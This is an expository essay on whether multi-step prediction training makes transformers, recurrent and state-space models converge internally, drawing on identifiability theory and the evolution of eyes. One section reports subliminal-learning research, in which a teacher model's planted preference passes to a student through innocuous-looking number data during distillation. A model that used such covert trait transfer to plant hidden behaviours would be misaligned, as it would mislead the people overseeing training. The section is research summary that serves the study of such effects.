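# Convergent structure in large models: does training on multi-step prediction give different architectures the same internal organisation?

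## Trained networks and the ways they can be alike inside

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to end up with similar internal structure. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training is the process of adjusting them until the function performs some task well. The architecture is the part that training leaves alone: the fixed plan of which quantities feed into which. Two networks can share an architecture and still differ in every weight, because training usually starts from random values. They can also differ in architecture and behave much alike. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, reported that a language model built without attention, the component at the centre of almost all large language models, matched attention-based models twice its size. Whether such models are also alike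 inside is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "alike" means and on what the training demanded. (Machine learning has an unrelated use of "convergence", for a training run that has settled.)

### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a model might put 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and 0.08 on "that". Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so it comes to 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The average penalty over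 a sequence of $T$ positions is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. At each position the model receives the true preceding text rather than its own earlier predictions, which is called teacher forcing. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers.

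A network first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer between input and output then computes a new vector for every position, and the numbers in it are called activations. A network's representation of an input at a given layer is this vector, or the set of these vectors when there are many inputs. The original transformer used vectors with 512 entries, and Jurafsky and Martin put the number of stacked layers in transformers at 12 to 96 or more. A vector is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has entries, so inputs can be described by the distances between them, the clusters they form and the directions along which they vary.

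In most current designs a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector at one position after $l$ layers and $F_l$ is what the next layer computes. The running sum is called the residual stream, a view that Jurafsky and Martin credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) write the layers of a transformer and of Mamba in this same form, so they can examine the residual stream in both of these otherwise dissimilar architectures.

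### How the architectures carry the past forward

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier position and consults it afresh at each step, by means of attention. From the vector at position $i$ a layer computes a query $q_i$, and from every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key determines how much position $j$ contributes:

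$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" can draw heavily on "chicken" and "road", no matter how far back they are. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel and then transforms each position separately. Memory use grows with the length of the text, and training computation grows with the square of that length.

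A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a single fixed-size vector, the hidden state. In a plain recurrent neural network (RNN) the update is $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1}+Wx_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input, $U$ and $W$ are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and $g$ is a nonlinear function. The state can in principle hold information from the first token, but the training signal from distant tokens tends to shrink to almost nothing as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) counters this with a second vector, the cell, and three gates that control how much of the old cell is kept, how much new content is added, and how much of the cell is passed to the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and no separate cell, and its new state is a blend of the old state and a newly computed candidate.

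State-space models also compress the past into a fixed-size state, but their update is linear in that state:

$$h_t=\bar{A}h_{t-1}+\bar{B}x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

With constant matrices, this computation can run in parallel over a whole sequence, which makes training fast, but the update treats every token alike. Gu and Dao show this weakness with a selective copying task, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A constant update cannot pick out the tokens to keep. In Mamba, $\bar{B}$, $C$ and a step size that controls how strongly new input displaces the old state all depend on the current token, so the model can store some tokens in its state and ignore others.

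Gu and Dao treat all of these designs as answers to the problem of compressing a long context into a small state. Attention, they write, "explicitly does not compress context at all", while a recurrent model is limited by what its state has kept. Some comparisons do not examine this large difference. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measure only the residual stream and leave out the state inside Mamba's layers, so any agreement they find concerns what the two models have computed at a given position and does not show whether they store the past in the same way.

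### Three senses of multi-step prediction

Prediction is multi-step if doing it well depends on more than the next step. At least three kinds of prediction fit this definition, and evidence about one is not automatically relevant to the others.

Ordinary next-token training on long sequences already counts as training on multi-step prediction. Each term of the loss concerns one token, but information that doesn't help predict the next token may lower the loss much later. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the plural "keys" does little to predict "to", but it determines the choice of "are" over "is" four words later. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden state of a recurrent network affects both the current output and the next hidden state, so training has to account for its effect on later losses. Similarly, later positions in a transformer use attention keys and values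 computed at earlier positions. However, a transformer can retrieve the plural from its original position when predicting the verb, whereas a recurrent network must carry it forward in its hidden state.

The training targets may instead cover several future tokens. At position $t$ the model then predicts $w_{t+1}$, $w_{t+2}$ and so on up to $w_{t+K}$, for example through a separate output layer for each distance, and the loss adds up the $K$ penalties. A model with every next-token probability right needs no new knowledge to do this, because the probability of a whole continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities. However, information about $w_{t+K}$ now has to be present in the representation at position $t$, before the tokens in between have appeared.

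Some tasks take a chain of steps even if the answer is a single token. Completing "(3 + 4) × 2 =" requires computing the sum before the product. These are steps of computation rather than positions in a text, and a network may carry them out in successive layers or write them down as tokens. Adding long numbers is a mild case. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums that span several tokens, where each output token is itself a sum modulo 1000 (the remainder after division by 1000).

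Standard pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, uses only next-token targets. It is multi-step by design only in the way the "keys" example illustrates, although the text will contain some arithmetic and some arguments that take several steps to follow. The information about the past that an ideal predictor would have to keep is its belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states of whatever produces the sequence.

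### Five levels of similarity

Two networks can be alike inside in at least five ways:

- Decodable information: a simple reader can recover the same facts about the input from both representations. The usual reader is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read one quantity from the activations.
- Global geometry: the two clouds of points have the same overall shape, so that distances between inputs agree and a rotation brings one cloud into line with the other.
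- Local neighbourhoods: each input has the same nearest neighbours in both representations, whatever the large-scale shape.
- Axes or features: the same individual units, or the same separately identifiable directions, respond to the same properties of the input.
- Mechanism: the weights carry out the same computation to produce and use the representation.

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) separates three of these levels by how much freedom each allows in mapping one network's activations onto another's. An unrestricted linear map tests whether the networks share information, a rotation or reflection tests whether they share geometry, and a reordering of the units tests whether they share axes.

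A toy case shows how the levels come apart. Suppose two networks each have a layer of two units, with these activations for four words:

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cup | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cups | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| cats | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In network A, the first unit marks plurals and the second marks animals. Network B has the same four points, one for each combination of these features, rotated by 45 degrees. All distances and nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. A probe can still find a plural direction in B by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results, but neither unit of B marks plurals or animals by itself. The two networks therefore share information, geometry and neighbourhoods, but their axes differ. If B's next layer undoes the rotation, the networks give identical outputs.

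Stretching, unlike turning, changes the geometry while preserving the information. Multiplying A's first unit by ten leaves the plural as easy to decode as before, but "cat" now lies ten times as far from "cats" as from "cup". Two networks could also have exactly A's activations on these words but use different mechanisms. One might set the first unit by checking for a final "s" and the other by looking up each word, in which case only the first would mark "bus" as plural.

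Real networks differ in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues compared convolutional image networks that had started from different random weights. These networks slide small filters across a picture. Randomly rotating one network's activations almost always made its individual units match the other network's units less closely, so the networks shared axes to some extent. In vision transformers, the same rotation made no detectable difference to the match.

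### Early work

The question is older than large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier, closely based on the convolutional network AlexNet, on the same images from different random starts. The copies' accuracies ended within 0.2 percentage points of one another. The researchers then paired units across networks by how closely their activations correlated. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in every network and others did not. Groups of units tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces even though the individual units differed, much as in the toy case above. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set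 of features together with the weights that connect them, so the claim covers mechanisms as well as features. They had found units that detect curves, and units that detect a change from coarse to fine detail, in image classifiers with four different architectures. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, and they had not yet made the systematic comparison of circuits needed to test it. Both studies used image classifiers, which do not predict sequences.

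### The claim

Applied to sequence models, and with a cause attached, the idea becomes a stronger claim:

> Training on multi-step prediction reliably gives networks similar internal structure across architectures.

"Reliably" here means that the result recurs over random starts and over reasonable changes in data and training settings, and that the similarity clearly exceeds what one would find between untrained networks. Occasional exceptions would not refute the claim, but one well-chosen pair of models is not enough to establish it. The claim is narrower than universality in one respect, since it does not require the same features to form in networks trained on different tasks.

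The claim that two trained networks are similar inside is incomplete without a level of comparison, because the same networks can be alike at one level and different at another. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, for example, find that transformers and state-space models agree closely in their local neighbourhoods but differ sharply in global geometry.

A comparison "across architectures" requires networks that carry information from earlier inputs forward in different ways, such as a transformer and an LSTM. The term is often used more loosely, as when Kapoor and colleagues call a comparison between two Pythia language models cross-architecture because one has more layers. Both models are transformers, so agreement between them is weak evidence about whether a recurrent network would develop the same structure.

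The claim that multi-step prediction gives different architectures the same internal organisation is causal, and causation may be the hardest part to establish. Besides their objective, networks trained on the same text share the statistics of that text and often the tokenizer, the program that cuts it into tokens. Fu and colleagues found a periodic pattern in the way many different models represent numbers, then found the same pattern in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved. To show that multi-step prediction causes a similarity, an experiment would have to vary how much success depends on later steps while keeping the data and tokenizer fixed.

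## The argument from convergent evolution, premise by premise

People who expect different architectures to develop the same internal structure often draw an analogy with the eye. Fu and colleagues borrow the phrase "convergent evolution" from biology, citing the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. Whether this example supports a claim about the internal structure of networks depends on which parts of those eyes evolved separately and which parts both groups inherited.

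### How often eyes evolved

In 1977 Salvini-Plawen and Mayr concluded that photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, had evolved essentially from nothing 40 to 65 times. In *The new biology*, Rose and Oakley (2007) attribute this estimate to the thinking of the time, when most biologists expected natural selection to shape each organ afresh for its function and gave less weight to what a species had inherited.

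An organ that evolves dozens of times should be fairly easy to evolve. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long it would take to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into a camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image on a sheet of receptors, the retina. The patch sinks into a pit, the opening of the pit narrows, and a lens forms in it. Stanford University's summary puts the whole path at 1,829 steps, each a change of no more than 1 percent. As *The Evolution of Complex Organs* explains, this was a theoretical model and not a simulation, and it allowed a change of only 0.005 percent per generation. The number of generations $n$ then follows from

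$$1.01^{1829} = 1.00005^{\,n}, \qquad n = \frac{1829\,\ln 1.01}{\ln 1.00005} \approx 364{,}000$$

The model assumes that selection always favours a sharper image. It shows that a light-sensitive patch can easily evolve into a camera eye, but not whether such a patch could also evolve into other good designs.

*A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* (Varney, Speiser and colleagues, 2024) dates camera eyes to at least 500 million years ago in vertebrates and 425 million in cephalopods. In both groups a lens at the front focuses an image on a retina at the back, but the retinas face opposite ways. Invertebrate receptors face the incoming light, as *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* describes, while vertebrate receptors point away from the light. The nerve fibres of a vertebrate eye therefore run across the front of the retina and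 pass back through it, which leaves a blind spot that an octopus doesn't have.

The differences extend to single molecules. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, explains that vertebrate receptors hold their light-sensitive proteins, the opsins, in modified cilia, whereas most invertebrate eyes use receptors with microvilli, tiny projections of the cell body. The two kinds of cell use different classes of opsin and different chains of chemical signals. Light makes the inside of a vertebrate receptor electrically more negative and the inside of a typical invertebrate one less negative. A vertebrate opsin releases its light-absorbing molecule after use, and separate enzymes have to restore the molecule, whereas an invertebrate opsin keeps the molecule and a second photon can reset it.

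Many animals see without a camera eye. The compound eye of an insect or a crab forms an image using many small units that each sample a different direction, instead of one large lens. Zoologists distinguish eight major types of animal eye, and molluscs alone have four of them, according to *De Novo Assembly and Characterization of Two Transcriptomes Reveal Multiple Light-Mediated Functions*. A dragonfly and a kingfisher may hunt over the same pond in daylight, but their eyes have quite different optics.

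### Homology, parallelism and inherited parts

Two species can share a trait for several reasons. Under Nilsson's strict definition, a shared trait is homologous if it has an unbroken history back to the same trait in a common ancestor. Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Parallelism is a narrower case, in which the lineages start from the same ancestral state and their underlying changes are also similar. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, add "function-only convergence", in which lineages reach the same function through different patterns of gene activity. They regard these as regions of a continuous spectrum.

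The camera eye looked like a clear case of convergence until the 1990s, when researchers found that mutations in corresponding genes cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. The gene is called *Pax6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies, and the common ancestor of the two groups already had a version of it. Gehring and Ikeo argued from this that the eyes of nearly all animals share a single origin. *Ciliary photoreceptors in the cerebral eyes of a protostome larva* contrasts their position with Salvini-Plawen and Mayr's view that eyes originated many times.

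Nilsson thinks the inference from *Pax6* is too quick. The gene becomes active repeatedly as an embryo develops, so its original role may have been to specify part of the nervous system or a single light-sensitive cell, rather than an eye. Genetic networks can also start operating in a new part of the body, which biologists call co-option. Experimenters have done this artificially in flies and frogs, making extra eyes grow by switching on developmental genes in the wrong place. Shubin, Tabin and Carroll (2009) use "deep homology" to describe organs that evolved separately but develop under the control of genes inherited from a common ancestor. Rose and Oakley argue that some parts are homologous across all eyes and others are not. *Pax6* and the opsins are ancient, while many lens proteins became part of the eye only recently.

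This weakens the count of 40 to 65. If dozens of lineages built their eyes from a shared set of genes, some of the similarity between those eyes is inherited, and fewer of them were independent trials.

Jiang and colleagues partly defend the argument with a model in which some deep homology could come from selection for a complex function, even if the lineages had no eye-like precursor in common. In the model, a vector $X$ lists the activity of the regulatory genes, $z$ lists the trait values that selection favours, and a matrix $C$ converts gene activity into trait values, so that $CX = z$. With two genes and one trait, a requirement such as $x_1 + x_2 = 10$ has infinitely many solutions. Adding a second trait that requires $x_1 - x_2 = 2$ leaves only $(6, 4)$. They simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes, starting from different states, and gene activity became more alike across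 lineages as the number of selected traits rose. However, the lineages in this model still share the same genes, and their gene activity converged less when the effects of those genes, the entries of $C$, could also evolve.

### Contingency and repetition

Biologists have long disagreed about how far evolution would repeat itself. In *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to the early seas and letting it run again. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* recounts that he expected a totally different outcome, because he saw the surviving species as a chance subset of many that could have worked just as well. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* separates two meanings of the "contingency" he stressed: events can be unpredictable, and a path can be open only to a lineage that has already taken certain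 earlier steps.

Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, used much of the same evidence to argue the opposite view. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises his reasoning: life on Earth offers a finite set of niches, the problems they pose have finitely many engineering solutions, and so evolution repeats itself. One of his examples in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) is that flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropod dinosaurs.

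Richard Lenski's laboratory has come closest to a replay. It has kept 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving separately for tens of thousands of generations. The populations changed in many of the same ways. But after more than 30,000 generations, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. Lenski's group concluded that small accidents in that population's history had made this possible. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations arose by chance but considers the result "of only parochial relevance". The vast majority of other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* can pick up the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange.

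I think both sides can be right here, because they are talking about different things.

Conway Morris asks whether at least one lineage will evolve the ability to use citrate, whereas Lenski's group asked whether a particular population would. A claim that training "reliably" produces a structure needs the second kind of repeatability. The other eleven populations count against that repeatability, because they started the same and lived under the same conditions but did not evolve this ability.

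Chitons, armoured molluscs that mostly live on rocks near the shore, provide a natural experiment. Varney and colleagues reconstructed the chiton family tree and found that vision had evolved at least four separate times in the past 260 million years, always from ancestors that had only simple sense organs in their shell plates. Two lineages have hundreds of small camera eyes with lenses made of shell material, and the other two have thousands of even smaller eyespots. Both arrangements give spatial vision, and chitons with either can live on the same rock.

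Whether a chiton lineage evolved shell eyes or eyespots correlates with the number of slits through which nerves leave its shell plates. Most species with shell eyes have 10 slits or fewer in the front plate, and those with eyespots have at least 14. In the genus *Chiton*, the extra slits came first, since the ancestor that preceded the eyespots probably had 12 or 13. The other eyespot lineage has no known eyeless members that could confirm the order, and four origins are a small sample. Still, this is good evidence that one selection pressure can lead to two stable solutions, and that an older, seemingly unrelated feature of the body can determine which one evolves.

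### The argument for networks

Applied to networks, the analogy gives an argument with three premises:

1. Unrelated lineages under the same pressure reached the same solution.
2. Networks with different architectures count as unrelated lineages.
3. Training on multi-step prediction puts the same pressure on all of them.
4. Therefore, these networks will come to share internal structure.

This is an argument from analogy, so even if all three premises are true, they make the conclusion at most probable. The argument also works only if "solution" in the first line means the same thing as "internal structure" in the last.

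The biology supports only a weaker form of premise 1, that lineages under similar pressure often reach one of a few solutions. Compound eyes and chiton eyespots are both exceptions to the stronger form. The usual examples are also a biased sample, because people notice the octopus eye because it resembles their own. A fair test would start with all the lineages under a given pressure and count how many reached each solution, which is close to what Varney and colleagues did.

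Premise 3, that the pressure is the same, holds better for networks than for animals in one respect. Selection acts on eyes through the behaviour they guide, as Nilsson emphasises, and a hunting squid and a grazing fish use their eyes for different things. Two language models can train on exactly the same tokens with the same loss. But the loss depends only on the model's outputs. Networks A and B in the toy case of cups and cats can give identical outputs and so have the same loss. Any preference between them has to come from something other than the prediction task, such as the optimiser or a penalty on large weights.

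The architecture also affects what a network must do internally to reduce the same loss. In the "keys" example, a recurrent network has to store the plural, while a transformer can look it up. Architecture is loosely like the slits in chiton shells, which are fixed in advance and make one solution easier to reach than another. The same pressure on two architectures therefore needn't favour the same internal arrangement.

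### Whether different architectures are independent

Premise 2 is the weakest of the three. A feature shared by two lineages is evidence about the pressure on them only to the extent that each developed it independently. Varney and colleagues placed chiton species on a family tree, worked out the likely state of each ancestor, and found four separate origins of eyes, rather than counting every species with eyes as a separate case. A survey of fifty language models needs the same treatment, since many of them may be fine-tuned versions of a few base models.

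Language models have family trees that can be recovered from their behaviour. *LLM DNA* (2025) compared models by their functional behaviour, built a tree with a standard method from biology, and generally recovered the real history without access to release dates, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, PhyloLM, which treats prompts as genes and the first four characters of each reply as the variant a model carries, then uses a formula from population genetics to turn the differences into a distance between models. Because these methods work from outputs, they show that ancestry affects behaviour but give little direct evidence about representations. They are still a reason to check whether a collection of models is independent before treating it that way.

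Models that share no weights can still share training data, and most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Whether that counts against their independence depends on the claim. If the claim is that any good predictor of English will develop a certain structure, then English text is part of the environment, like the physics of light under which all eyes evolved, and sharing it doesn't make the models less independent. But the claim about multi-step prediction is that the training objective causes the structure, so the shared text is a rival explanation. It is a strong one where the pattern is already present in simple word counts, as Fu and colleagues found for numbers.

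A tokenizer is harder to regard as part of the environment, because people design it before training starts and it fixes the units in which a model receives and predicts text. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models through a fingerprint in token space, found that raw scores overstate the similarity within model families that have a large shared vocabulary. Groups of models with a common lineage still stood out after correction for this. The order of the training data made no visible difference. Pairs of Pythia models of different sizes scored 0.463 if they had seen identical streams of tokens and 0.462 if the streams and their order differed. Not all shared conditions inflate similarity, so researchers have to check them one at a time.

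Design components also pass between architectures. Transformers and Mamba both have residual connections, the additions that build up the residual stream. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM lacked a structure that the other architectures had developed, but acquired it once the researchers added residual connections. This is close to deep homology, in which a common component underlies a similarity between systems that otherwise look unrelated. Engineers copied the component from one kind of network to another, so it was not inherited from a single ancestral design. Bacteria similarly acquire genes from other species, a process that Rose and Oakley say makes a simple branching tree of life untenable. Optimisers spread in the same way, and most developers train with Adam or a close relative.

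Comparing a transformer with a recurrent network still has some use. The two handle the past differently, so agreement between them rules out attention as the necessary cause, but not the tokenizer, the residual connections or the text.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation relates some models more directly. A student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, either text that the teacher has written or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Developers commonly use distillation to make small models from large ones. Similarity between a student and its teacher is then due to descent, even if their architectures differ.

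Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can pass on more than the visible content of the data, an effect they named subliminal learning. In the set-up described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction about cats. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that, in the original work, the trait passed on when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had started from different weights.

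Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical explanation, which is easiest to follow for a small change and a squared-error loss. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher then moves to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Its outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student still at $\theta_0$ that takes a small training step towards those outputs changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's own change gives

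$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its derivatives are then different.

Failed transfers are more informative about convergence than successful ones. If every network trained on similar text developed the same internal links between animals and numbers, transfer would not require a shared starting point. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the links are mostly accidents of a particular set of weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the links were meaningful,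 like the one between cats and nine lives, noise should have weakened them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an attempt to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models failed in both directions.

Later work has shown that the original finding was too absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which they could vary the starting weights, the training text and its order separately. They counted the students that ended up preferring the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much those students' preference had risen.

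| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
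| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so it does not require a shared initialisation, but it was far stronger within a single model. In Pythia, the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data. In OLMo, however, shared text mattered slightly more than shared starting weights. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so the bottom row provides no evidence about recurrent networks.

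Transfer between unrelated models may also be fairly superficial. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer within a model remained in Pythia. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, but those probabilities also cover animal names. In one variant of the experiment, removing the animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

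The effect is still disputed. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and they regard it as a fragile by-product of fine-tuning with the add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained it with full fine-tuning. The strong results come from models with a common origin, and training models separately on similar text does not reliably reproduce whatever carries the trait.

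In distillation, a student with its own starting weights inherits its teacher's behaviour but has to learn its own way to produce it, which makes distillation an unusual kind of descent. A fine-tuned copy of a base model is closer to biological offspring because it inherits the weights themselves. A study of convergence should exclude both kinds of relative, or at least count each family only once.

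### What the eye case licenses

Vertebrate and octopus eyes have the same function and a similar gross design. Both form an image with a lens and a retina, but they differ in which way the retina faces, the type of receptor and the chemistry that turns light into a signal. By analogy, we can reasonably expect networks under the same predictive pressure to extract much of the same information, and perhaps to arrange it in a broadly similar way. The analogy gives no comparable reason to expect the same axes or the same mechanism. That would need a separate argument, such as the one in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), which is based on the small number of minimal solutions to hard tasks. Even a common gross design is uncertain, since insects see well with compound eyes, which have a different gross design.

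## Same behaviour, different internal structure

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it matters how far those outputs determine its internal structure. This is partly a mathematical question, known as identifiability. A representation is identifiable up to a certain kind of transformation if any two models with the same outputs must have representations that differ only by a transformation of that kind.

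### What identical outputs imply

Most language models and image classifiers end in the same way. Their layers together turn an input $x$ into a final vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, the embedding. Every possible output $y$, a token or a class label, has a vector $g(y)$ of its own, the unembedding. The dot product of the two is the score, or logit, of that output, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

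$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives every output the same probability as the first model on every input. If the models also meet the diversity condition, their final representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, meaning that a single invertible matrix $A$ satisfies $f(x)=Af'(x)$ for every input $x$. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) is an early source of this theorem, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof.

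The proof compares each output $y_i$ with a fixed reference output $y_0$. In the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the denominator of the softmax cancels. Since the two models agree on this ratio,

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y_i)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

Take $M$ such outputs and let the differences between unembeddings form the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and therefore

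$$f(x)=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}f'(x)=Af'(x)$$

This result does not depend on how the layers compute $f$. As Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the two models may have different architectures and any number of layers, provided they have the same set of outputs and their final vectors are the same size. A transformer and an LSTM with exactly the same next-token probabilities in every context would have linearly equivalent final representations.

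The diversity condition ensures that the matrices have inverses. There must be $M$ outputs whose differences from the reference are linearly independent, so the model must have at least $M+1$ outputs, and its embeddings must also vary in all $M$ directions. GPT-2 meets the requirement on outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about a thousand entries. *All or None* (2024) gives an example that fails it, with three tokens whose unembeddings are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first entry of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to all three scores, so the softmax cancels it. A second model could add a wave to that entry without changing any output, and no linear map would remove the wave.

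The theorem covers only the final representation because it is the only one from which the scores are computed linearly. Earlier activations pass through further nonlinear layers, which different models can arrange differently. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

Even in the final layer, the guarantee covers only decodable information. We could use $A$ to convert a linear probe trained on one model into a probe for the other. But $A$ may stretch the representations, as in the toy case of cups and cats, so it need not preserve geometry, neighbourhoods or axes. Two models with identical outputs could therefore score poorly on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure that is sensitive to such stretching.

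### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

If $p$ is the true source of the data, this divergence is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting $p'$ instead. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even a tiny divergence does not imply an almost linear relation between the representations.

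Their construction works with as few as four labels and two-entry vectors. The embedding of each picture depends only on its label:

| Label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The second model swaps cat and dog. In both models each label's unembedding points the same way as the embeddings of its pictures, but has length 10. For a picture of a cat, the right label then scores 10 and the wrong ones score 0, 0 and −10, whichever model one uses. The probability of "cat" is

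$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+2+e^{-10}}\approx 0.9999$$

and the other three labels do equally well on their own pictures. The models disagree only about very unlikely answers. For the cat, the first model gives "ship" a probability of 0.000045 and "truck" 0.000000002, and the second model reverses these. The KL divergence is about 0.00045, and it falls to about 0.00000004 if the unembeddings have length 20.

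Yet no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. Cats and trucks lie exactly opposite each other in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second they are at right angles. Adding a constant shift to the map would not help. Cats are also closer to ships than to trucks in the first model, while the reverse is true in the second. A linear probe can separate the labels spelled with a "c" (cat and truck) from the other two in the second model, but not in the first.

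Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other. As they lengthened the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the correlation stayed at about 0.001. They point out that language has the same feature, because often only a few next tokens are plausible. A model can rearrange the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary, like those of "truck" and "ship" here, with almost no increase in loss.

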